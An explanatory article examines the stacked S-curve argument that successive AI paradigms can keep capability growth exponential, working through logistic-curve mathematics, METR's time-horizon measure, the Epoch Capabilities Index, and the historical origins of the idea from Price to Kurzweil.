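# Do New Paradigms Keep AI Progress Exponential? The Stacked S-Curve Argument and What Would Count Against It

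## What are S-curves, AI paradigms and capability trends?

The stacked S-curve argument is that artificial intelligence could keep improving exponentially even though every method of improving it eventually levels off. An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then flattens at a ceiling. A paradigm is a general method of improving AI that developers can scale up with more data or computing power. According to the argument, progress within each paradigm follows an S-curve, but a new paradigm takes over as the main source of progress while the old one is levelling off, so the total keeps growing. This takeover is called a succession. The argument combines a descriptive claim, that AI has progressed through such successions so far, with a predictive claim, that the next paradigm will arrive soon enough, and be large enough, to maintain the overall rate. The descriptive claim doesn't imply the predictive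 one, because the timely arrival of new methods in the past doesn't guarantee that another will follow.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to state its speed is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is $d$ and the quantity starts at $x_0$, its value after time $t$ is $x_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Here is a quantity that starts at one minute and doubles every seven months:

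| Months elapsed | Value (minutes) | Added since the row above | Logarithm of the value (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 16 | 8 | 1.20 |
| 35 | 32 | 16 | 1.51 |
| 42 | 64 | 32 | 1.81 |

After 70 months the value is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. Each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, so on ordinary graph paper the curve looks flat for a long time and then seems to take off. Where it seems to take off depends only on the scale of the axes. On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications (the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100), so an exponential becomes a straight line with no apparent takeoff, and its slope is the growth rate.

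On such a plot, growth can slow even while the quantity increases by more at each step. If the value goes from 4 minutes to 8 and then to 14, the second step adds 6 minutes, compared with 4 in the first. But the line becomes less steep, because the value doubled in the first step and grew by a factor of only 1.75 in the second.

### The logistic curve

The standard mathematical S-curve is the logistic curve, also known as a sigmoid:

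$$f(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, and $r$ is the growth rate at the start, when the quantity is still far below the ceiling and its doubling time is about $0.69/r$. The date of the inflection point, when the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, is $t_0$. At $t = t_0$ the exponential term equals 1, so the inflection point of a logistic curve is at half its ceiling, $K/2$.

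A little calculus gives the proportional growth rate at any moment, which is $r(1 - f/K)$. The slowdown therefore does not begin at the inflection point. It is there from the start, and it grows in step with the share of the ceiling that the quantity has already reached. It is just very small at first. Take a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 that begins by doubling every year and has its inflection point in year 10, and set it beside the pure exponential that it resembles early on:

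| Year | Logistic curve | Pure exponential | Logistic: growth factor over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 3.91 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 1.98 |
| 6 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 200 | 250 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 800 | 4,000 | 1.20 |
| 14 | 941 | 16,000 | 1.06 |

For the first six years, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference between the two curves. The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so the gap is 6% at 6% of the ceiling and 50% at half the ceiling.

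Early data also carry almost no information about how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling in this example were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the reading in year 4 would be 15.6 instead of 15.4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its own trend. In the explanatory notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it points out that tiny changes in the early data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. This problem affects every dispute about which curve fits.

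### Where AI progress has come from

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. Developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, and the network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers scale up pretraining by using larger networks, more text and more computing power. It became the main source of progress around 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-2 and then the much larger GPT-3, and for several years afterwards developers improved their models mostly by scaling it up.

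In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. Before 2024, developers already used RL to make chatbots helpful and polite, with human ratings as the reward. The version that matters most for capability trends uses tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. It became a main source of progress in the second half of 2024. Because people don't have to rate each attempt, developers can run the process at enormous scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, credits RL with gains in coding and mathematics but describes it as harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing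 a new direction for research.

Its best-known product is the reasoning model, which has learned, largely through RL, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to attract wide attention. Reasoning models also gave developers something new to scale, inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than while training. A model that writes out several pages of working before answering uses far more inference compute than one that replies at once, and it tends to do better on hard problems. This computation adds to the cost of every question, whereas a training run is a one-off cost. Reasoning models and inference compute both became main sources of progress in late 2024.

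These dates coincide, which makes it hard to count paradigms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a statistical study by a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds a clear speed-up on three of the four capability measures it examines, at about the time reasoning models appeared. It also notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and the practice of writing out intermediate steps all arrived within the same few months. The capability data alone cannot show how much each contributed. Whether RL and inference compute count as one paradigm or two is partly a matter of definition.

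### METR's time horizon

To show that AI progress is exponential, we need a measure that can keep growing. METR uses the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Scores on a single test are unsuitable because they stop at 100%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the measure in three steps. They first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed professionals on them. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. Writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate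 the times themselves.

Next they had each AI model attempt each task about eight times, turned every result into a success or a failure, and fitted this formula:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When $t = h$, the difference of logarithms is zero and the formula gives one half. The formula is symmetrical around the horizon on a logarithmic scale. If a model with a 100-minute horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks five times shorter (20 minutes), the formula predicts that it will succeed on 20% of tasks five times longer (500 minutes). This example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were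 four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%.

The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

The logistic curve in the formula is easy to confuse with the logistic curves that people use this measure to argue about. The curve in the formula is plotted against task length rather than time. It describes how a single model performs as tasks get longer, and it could have the same shape whether AI progress were speeding up or had stopped.

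A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a model's tasks can be, not how long it can work unsupervised, though it is often misread that way. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tenfold increases in the horizon may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

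### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Suppose models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and models B and C were both tested on a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be compared even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

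Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. Their formula closely resembles METR's:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all 1,324 scores in the collection. The big difference from METR's method is that this one doesn't use human times and estimates a benchmark's difficulty entirely from how models do on it. It doesn't use release dates either, so any trend over time comes from the scores and isn't assumed. Epoch AI has since updated the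 index, which by its count covered 41 benchmarks by June 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistical method to get better estimates of uncertainty.

The formula fixes only differences between capabilities, so the zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so its lead over GPT-5 is four-fifths of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Calling it 11% more capable than GPT-5 would be meaningless, just as it is meaningless to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10.

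On the ECI, people look for "exponential progress" in the form of a straight line, because an index with an arbitrary zero has no meaningful doubling time. That line can be linked to exponential growth through METR's time horizon measure. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On their original scale, each extra unit of capability goes with a time horizon about 40 times longer. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a time horizon that doubles roughly every four months.

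### The headline doubling times

Kwa and colleagues at METR originally estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, nearly twelve doublings. The researchers noted even then that o3 lay above the trend line and that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

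Later data confirmed this. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling time quoted from this series therefore needs a starting date.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest published doubling time, about 3.6 months, which is roughly half the original seven. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 in a year and 11 in two years. At 3.6 months, the factors are about 10 and 100. The new doubling time is a little longer than the 89 days from January, but the difference does not show a slowdown, because the November update introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks.

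A single logistic curve cannot produce a doubling time that shortens, as the time horizon's has since 2019. The curve's proportional growth rate starts near $r$ and only falls, so on a logarithmic plot the curve only bends downward. If the time horizon is a sound measure, fitting the record requires either more than one S-curve or a curve of some other shape.

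## How can a series of S-curves add up to an exponential?

Several S-curves can fit a record that a single one cannot, but together they can produce almost any shape, including a straight line, a staircase, an exponential or a plateau. The shape depends on how much larger each curve is than the one before and how long the next one takes to arrive.

### Adding S-curves

The simplest model adds the curves together. Number the paradigms, and let paradigm $i$ have the ceiling $K_i$ and reach its inflection point at time $t_i$:

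$$S(t) = \sum_i \frac{K_i}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_i)}}$$

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses a sum of this kind to describe the transistor density of Intel's chips, with a separate ceiling, date and speed estimated for each curve. If all of these can vary freely, the sum can take almost any rising shape, so we need two rules to get an exponential. First, each ceiling is $g$ times the previous one, so $K_i = K_0\, g^i$. Second, a new curve arrives every $T$ years, so $t_i = iT$.

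Now compare the total at one moment with the total $T$ years later. Each curve has moved to the position its successor will reach $T$ years after that, and the successor is $g$ times as tall. Over a long series the whole picture therefore repeats itself at $g$ times the size:

$$S(t + T) = g \cdot S(t)$$

A quantity that multiplies by $g$ every $T$ years grows at an average rate of $\ln(g)/T$, and its doubling time is $T/\log_2 g$. Some examples:

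| Step in the ceiling ($g$) | Wait between paradigms ($T$) | Growth rate per year, $\ln(g)/T$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 1.04 | 8 months |
| 8 | 4 years | 0.52 | 16 months |
| 2 | 2 years | 0.35 | 24 months |
| 64 | 4 years | 1.04 | 8 months |

In the first row, a step of 8 is three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months. Waiting twice as long between steps halves the growth rate. A smaller step also lowers it, and a step of 2 gives a third of the original rate. The last row shows that a long wait doesn't lower the long-run growth rate if the step that follows is large enough.

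The steepness $r$ of the individual curves doesn't appear in the growth rate. It only has to be larger than $\ln(g)/T$, meaning that a new paradigm must at first grow faster than the total it is going to take over. Beyond that, $r$ affects how smooth the path is. Suppose $g = 8$, $T = 2$ years, and each curve takes about 1.1 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. One curve with a ceiling of 100 has its inflection point in year 0, and the next, with a ceiling of 800, has its inflection point in year 2:

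| Year | Total | Steady exponential | Total: growth factor over the past six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 65 | – |
| 0.5 | 104 | 109 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 127 | 183 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 210 | 307 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 516 | 516 | 2.46 |
| 2.5 | 835 | 869 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1,015 | 1,461 | 1.22 |
| 3.5 | 1,678 | 2,456 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 4,131 | 4,131 | 2.46 |

The long-run doubling time is 8 months, but measuring only the second half of the first year would give 21 months, and measuring only the second half of the second year would give less than 5. If each curve took twice as long to climb, neighbouring curves would overlap and the growth factor for each half-year would stay between 1.63 and 1.73. A succession of S-curves can therefore produce either a smooth record or a lumpy one.

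People often picture the argument as an envelope curve, a smooth line along the tops of the successive S-curves. An envelope counts only the best paradigm at any time, instead of adding them all up. If each paradigm's ceiling is 8 times the previous one, there is little difference between the envelope and the sum, because all the earlier ceilings combined come to only a seventh of the newest one.

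The rule about ceilings is the harder one to meet. If every paradigm has the same ceiling, then $g = 1$, $\ln(g) = 0$, and the total gains the same amount every $T$ years, so growth is linear. After ten paradigms, doubling the total would take ten more, even if each arrived on schedule. If the ceilings rise as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster than linear but still slower than any exponential.

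A sum of a limited number of S-curves must eventually flatten, whatever data it is fitted to. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fit a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since the 1950s. They find that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024, and they project that it will fade around 2035 to 2040 if no fundamental innovation emerges. The data determine those dates, but any fit of this kind would predict a fade, because the formula has no curve for a paradigm that nobody has invented yet. The counts of systems, and of research papers in a second dataset, also measure activity in the field, which could level off while capabilities kept growing.

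### Multiplying S-curves

Adding may be the wrong way to combine paradigms. A model trained to reason depends on what it learned in pretraining, and reasoning makes that knowledge more useful. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, therefore multiply the contributions, an assumption that they say still needs substantial work to validate. Their Theorem 3.1 describes what happens to a product of $k$ logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

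$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Here $x$ is time, $\sigma$ is the standard logistic function with a ceiling of 1, and the inflection points lie at $\alpha, 2\alpha, \ldots, k\alpha$. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for $f$ in three phases:

- Up to $x = 0$, before any inflection point, $f$ is proportional to $e^{kx}$, give or take a factor of five. This is exponential growth at rate $k$.
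- Between $x = 0$ and $x = k\alpha$, $f$ is approximately $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(k - \tfrac{x}{\alpha})^2\big)$.
- From $x = k\alpha$ onwards, $f$ lies between one quarter and 1. Growth is nearly over.

There is a simple reason for this pattern. When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. A logistic curve that starts out growing at rate 1 and has reached the share $f_i$ of its ceiling grows at rate $1 - f_i$, so the product grows at

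$$\frac{d \ln f}{dx} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - f_i(x))$$

Each term is close to 1 long before its curve's inflection point, exactly one half at that point, and close to 0 long after it. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of factors that have not yet passed their inflection points. With four factors and a spacing of 4, it goes like this:

| Time $x$ | Factors past their inflection point | Growth rate | Doubling time |
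|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3.88 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 18 | 4 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

Ge and colleagues call the middle phase "squared exponential growth", which could easily suggest something faster than an exponential. A function such as $e^{x^2}$ would indeed be faster. But the square in their formula has a minus sign in front of it, and the logarithm of $f$ is

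$$\ln f \approx -\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

Its slope is $k - x/\alpha$, which falls linearly from $k$ at $x = 0$ to zero at $x = k\alpha$. (The exact growth rate in this phase is mostly about half a unit higher, because the formula is an approximation.) On a logarithmic plot, the curve is the left half of an upside-down parabola, flattening throughout. The paper describes progress in this phase as continuing "exponentially until the final inflection point", but adds that the base of the exponent shrinks as the components level off. Growth with a steadily shrinking base is not exponential, so only the second description is accurate.

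So the growth rate of a fixed set of $k$ paradigms falls from $k$ to 0 and never rises. The theorem's product is therefore a poor match for the time horizon record, whose doubling time has shortened since 2019.

### What a paradigm contributes before it exists

In the theorem, all $k$ factors grow at full speed from the beginning and differ only in when they stop, so no paradigm takes over from another. At $x = 2$ in the table above, the fourth factor has reached less than a millionth of its ceiling, yet it contributes as much to the growth rate as any other factor ever does.

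This comes from the left tail of the logistic curve, the long early stretch where the curve is very low but growing exponentially. When the curves are added, this tail barely affects the total, but when they are multiplied, doubling even a tiny factor doubles the product. Taken literally, the theorem's model implies that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was already improving GPT-2 in 2019, years before developers used it to train reasoning models.

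A more realistic factor stays at 1 until its paradigm arrives, and then climbs to some multiplier $m$:

$$F_i(t) = 1 + (m - 1)\,\sigma\big(r(t - t_i)\big)$$

Setting the second term to zero before the arrival date gives a sharper start. Ge and colleagues do something very similar in the model they fit to METR's time horizons. Its reasoning factor is $1 + \gamma_2 \cdot h_{\text{reasoning}}$, and $h_{\text{reasoning}}$ is zero for any AI model without reasoning training. The factor is then 1, which leaves the base model's capability unchanged. In this version, which the theorem doesn't cover, the growth rate can fall as pretraining levels off and then rise again when reasoning arrives, as expected when one paradigm succeeds another.

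If a new factor of this kind arrives every $T$ years, each with the same multiplier $m$, the total multiplies by $m$ every $T$ years and grows at a rate of $\ln(m)/T$. The sum gives the same result, but it requires each new paradigm to be $g$ times as large as the last. In the product, paradigms of equal size are enough because each one multiplies whatever is already there.

Successive paradigms can be equal in size when measured as multipliers but increasingly large when measured in minutes. Suppose three paradigms in a row each multiply the time horizon by 8, taking it from 1 minute to 8, then 64, then 512. They add 7, 56 and 448 minutes, so each adds 8 times as much as the one before. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, they would appear as three steps of the same height, and if they came at equal intervals, they would follow a straight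 line. Anyone who says that the next paradigm only has to be as big as the last one is assuming a logarithmic scale, and therefore that each paradigm multiplies the time horizon.

A limited number of paradigms still limits total growth. With $k$ factors, the product levels off at $m^k$ times its starting value. Ge and colleagues likewise conclude that exponential progress in their own model ends if breakthroughs stop.

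### The regularity that the argument needs

In both models, the S-curves explain why growth slows within a paradigm, but the total keeps growing at the same rate only because of the assumptions about when new paradigms arrive and how large they are. The ratio $\ln(g)/T$ has to stay roughly constant, and the levelling-off of each curve doesn't ensure that it will.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, states this second regularity explicitly. It argues that the time between advances tends to stay roughly constant because a growing number of researchers makes up for discoveries getting harder. It also says the next paradigm should start wherever language models stop improving and continue "at the same rate". The essay gives a reason for the constant timing but much less support for the constant rate. The landmark discoveries it lists are also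 unevenly spaced. The last five date from 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, leaving gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. If those advances had all been equally large, growth would have been more than twenty times as fast in the last gap as in the first. Hindsight may explain part of this pattern, because people remember recent advances in finer detail, so a list made today will be more crowded towards the end.

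The faster the trend, the larger the step each new paradigm must provide. If paradigms arrive every two years, each one must multiply the time horizon by about 11 to maintain METR's original doubling time, but by about 100 to maintain the recent one. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration in its capability measures to reasoning models, so a new paradigm can evidently change the overall rate, not just maintain it. A slowdown would fit the two models just as well.

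Growth can also be faster than exponential. If the step stays at 8 but each wait is half as long as the one before, starting from two years, then infinitely many paradigms would arrive within four years and the total would approach infinity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly finds that when AI systems help to build their successors, growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero, however quickly the improvements grow. Economists call exponential growth in such models a "knife-edge" case because it requires one parameter to have exactly the right value.

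In practice, the value only has to be nearly right. If each wait were 10% longer than the last, again starting from two years, the doubling time would take about 19 years to double. The record for time horizons begins only in 2019, so a drift that slow would be very hard to see in it.

### What irregular arrivals do

Real inventions arrive at irregular intervals. Over a long enough period, the average growth rate still settles at the average of $\ln(g)$ divided by the average wait, so uneven waits with the same average leave it unchanged. Uneven steps with the same average do lower it. For example, two steps of 8 multiply the total by 64, while steps of 2 and 14, which also average 8, multiply it by only 28.

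Over shorter periods, irregular waits matter a great deal. Suppose six paradigms arrive after waits of 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4 years, and each multiplies the total by 8. The average wait is two years and the average doubling time is 8 months, as before. But the doubling time is 4 months for the first four years and 16 months for the next eight. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first four years would expect the total to multiply by about 17 million over the next eight, but it would multiply by only 64.

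Chip density is a real example. Burg and Ausubel find six waves of growth between 1959 and 2013. In each, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely moved for at least three. Their estimates for the first five waves imply quite different growth rates from one wave to the next:

| Waves | Years between midpoints | Rise in the ceiling | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
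| First to second | 6 | 19-fold | 17 months |
| Second to third | 8 | 8-fold | 32 months |
| Third to fourth | 11 | 11-fold | 38 months |
| Fourth to fifth | 8 | 22-fold | 22 months |

The average over the whole stretch is about 26 months. This can fairly be called exponential growth over four decades, but anyone who used the average to plan the next five years could have been badly wrong.

Many small paradigms would make the total grow much more steadily than a few large ones. Suppose that paradigms arrive independently, that three are expected in six years, and that each multiplies the total by 8. Two, three or four arrivals would all be unremarkable, and they would multiply the total by 64, 512 or 4,096. Now replace each large paradigm with a hundred small improvements of about 2% each, also arriving independently. The chance variations mostly cancel, and the total would typically grow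 by a factor of between 360 and 730. A very straight trend is therefore easier to explain by many modest improvements than by a few breakthroughs, unless something coordinates the breakthroughs.

Without such coordination, lost time is never made up. If one paradigm arrives two years late in the example with $g = 8$ and $T = 2$, and all later ones follow at the usual interval, growth returns to its old rate but the total stays a factor of 8 below the old trend line. Getting back to the line would take a paradigm that multiplied the total by 64 instead of 8, or one that came two years early. If the next paradigm never comes, the total stays at the last ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from 2026, gives the air speed record as an example. Several generations of engine raised the record in turn, until nobody was willing to pay for the next one.

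Coordination could come from developers searching harder for a new method when the old one stalls. Astral Codex Ten expects AI companies to do this, spending a few months trying out existing proposals. That would make the waits between methods shorter and more regular, but it would not increase the gain from each one.

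## Where did the argument come from, and how is it made for AI?

Historians and engineers were stacking S-curves decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. At first they treated a new curve as one of several things that might follow when an old one flattened. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, turned this possibility into a law of technology. People who apply the argument to AI mostly keep his conclusion but add another reason for it, that rich companies will look for the next method as soon as they need one.

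### Price and escalation

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, studied the growth of science by counting things such as papers, journals and scientists. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he observed that a quantity that has reached its ceiling often starts growing again, which he called "escalation". *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001) quotes his description, in which a "new logistic curve rises phoenix-like on the ashes of the old". His examples include the energy of particle accelerators, the number of universities and the number of known chemical elements.

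Price attached a condition that later versions of the argument tend to drop. The new curve appears if "a slight change of definition of the thing that is being measured" allows the new phenomenon to count equally with the old. Changing the definition is harmless for accelerators, because energy means the same thing whichever machine produces it. It matters more for universities, whose number can start rising again just because people agree to call a new kind of institution a university.

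The 2001 paper also turns escalation into an equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r_0\,x\,\left|1-\frac{x}{X_1}\right|\left|1-\frac{x}{X_2}\right|\cdots\left|1-\frac{x}{X_k}\right|$$

Here $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ are the successive ceilings, and each new term enters when its stage begins. The equation is meant to produce a staircase of S-curves. But when $x$ reaches $X_1$, the first term is zero, so growth is zero too, however many terms follow. Taken literally, the equation lets the quantity approach its first ceiling but never pass it. The new paradigm has to lift the quantity past that ceiling from outside the equation.

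The paper then fits thirteen events, from the Big Bang to the computer, to a single line on which each event is about 4.6 times closer to the present than the one before. Printing and the computer fall on the line only if "the present" is the year 2135, and the paper used the theory to help choose the events. A good fit is weak evidence when the end date and the events can be chosen this freely.

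Price, who described escalation, was more careful and did not assume it would happen when he thought growth faced a real ceiling. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (de Solla Price, 1965), he estimated that science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for almost three centuries, growing nearly a millionfold. But since about 1950, growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further behind the old trend. He expected the change from free growth to saturation to take about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years. Developing countries might keep the world total growing at its usual rate, but for the leading countries he forecast no new curve, only "some new and yet unspecified way of life".

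Price's readers in astronomy kept some of this caution. In *Big and Small* (2010), the radio astronomer Ekers takes from Price three possible outcomes when growth reaches a ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a new technology or a reorganisation starts another period of exponential growth. Only the third fits the stacked S-curve argument. According to *The History of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA)* (2012), Ekers had already used Price's work at a conference in 1990 to argue that radio telescopes would keep improving exponentially.

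He also draws what he calls a "rather simplified conclusion" that fields die when they stop growing exponentially, so every field that is still active must be growing exponentially. If that is right, it weakens the historical case for succession, because anyone who looks only at active fields will find successions everywhere, even if most ceilings in the history of technology were never passed.

The third outcome also covers both new methods and greater spending. In Ekers's account, science got past some of its ceilings by spending more, as facilities passed from individual researchers to institutes, then nations, then groups of nations. Each step removed a limit on resources without requiring a new method. This can't go on indefinitely, because there is no larger funder after a group of nations.

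Braun, in *The Square Kilometer Array Interferometer*, describes the exponential as a set of "sub-tracks", each of which belongs to one technology and tends to saturate. He writes that staying on the curve demands the continuous development of new technologies, but he does not say that they will always arrive. A field that falls well below the curve, he writes, can expect fewer discoveries.

### Forecasting with envelope curves

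In the 1960s forecasters began to use the same picture to predict, drawing an envelope curve over the record of successive technologies and extending it into the future. Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist, helped popularise the method in his 1969 book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*. By 1977 it was established enough that Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, written for NATO's aerospace advisory group, listed it among the standard techniques.

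The case for extrapolating trends is that experts are often too pessimistic. In *Forecasting the Future*, Herman Kahn recommends simple extrapolation, as long as the trend already includes the rate of innovation. Kahn, who founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank where Ayres also worked, thought that journalists using this method had in many cases made better forecasts than very skilled scientists and engineers. A plausible reason is that the engineers who know a technology best also know its limits best, and can easily mistake them for the limits of the whole field.

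An envelope forecast avoids this mistake because the forecaster doesn't have to know what the next technology is. But for the same reason, the curve doesn't show whether there is one. Hetman similarly complains that projection in general assumes past conditions will continue, and so gives the past too much influence over the future.

Ayres later tried to explain what causes the curves. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) defines a technology's life cycle as the period from one major breakthrough to the next major barrier. Research is most productive just after the breakthrough, then yields less as researchers exhaust the opportunities it opened, which produces the S-curve. The barriers are often quite specific. Scientists in the seventeenth century knew that navigation required a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. The eventual solution needed good spring steel, which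 nobody could easily make until Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s.

Ayres believes that people who know a field can usually see major opportunities coming. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, worked in different cities and both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876. But Ayres calls the exact timing of breakthroughs "very difficult to predict". Inventors typically worked for years or decades, with false starts, before they got past a barrier. The predictive claim depends on timing as well, so his view supports only half of it.

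### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil proposed his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he defines a paradigm as a method or approach to solving a problem. A paradigm provides exponential growth "until the method exhausts its potential", and then a paradigm shift "enables exponential growth to continue". He describes each paradigm as an S-curve.

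Kurzweil's main example is computing, where he counts five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay-based machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy for 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. By his estimate, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The stacked S-curve argument only needs new paradigms to keep growth going, but Kurzweil thinks they also make it faster. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he adds that the rate of paradigm shifts itself doubles every decade.

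Kurzweil also named the sixth paradigm in advance. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. In 2001 he mentioned carbon nanotubes, which already worked in laboratories, along with optical, DNA and quantum computing. By 2005 he called the sixth paradigm "three-dimensional molecular computing". Naming it made his forecast easier to prove wrong than an envelope curve that doesn't specify which technology comes next. Silicon chips still do nearly all of the world's computing.

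Why expect a successor at all? Kurzweil gives several reasons in the 2001 essay:

- Each stage supplies better tools for creating the next. Engineers use computers to design faster computers.
- As a technology becomes more effective, people put more money and effort into it.
- Technology does not run out of what it feeds on. Rabbits in a new habitat eventually run out of food and space, but technology draws on its own accumulated order, on human ingenuity and on changing markets. The physical limits of computing are more than a century away.
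- It has happened before, at least four times in the history of computing.
- Candidates for the next paradigm are already in development.

The feedback between tools and progress is the most substantial of these, because it is a mechanism and not just a pattern. But it only explains why people get better at searching for methods. Whether a better method is within reach, and whether its ceiling is high enough, depends on the technology. Fields that stalled also had human ingenuity and markets. The four successions are encouraging, but they all come from one technology, which Kurzweil chose because it had kept growing. He writes that human technology has followed an exponential pattern since its inception. Ekers gives a good counterexample in the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator from about 80 BC. It was extraordinary for its time, but the technology behind it then disappeared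 for a millennium.

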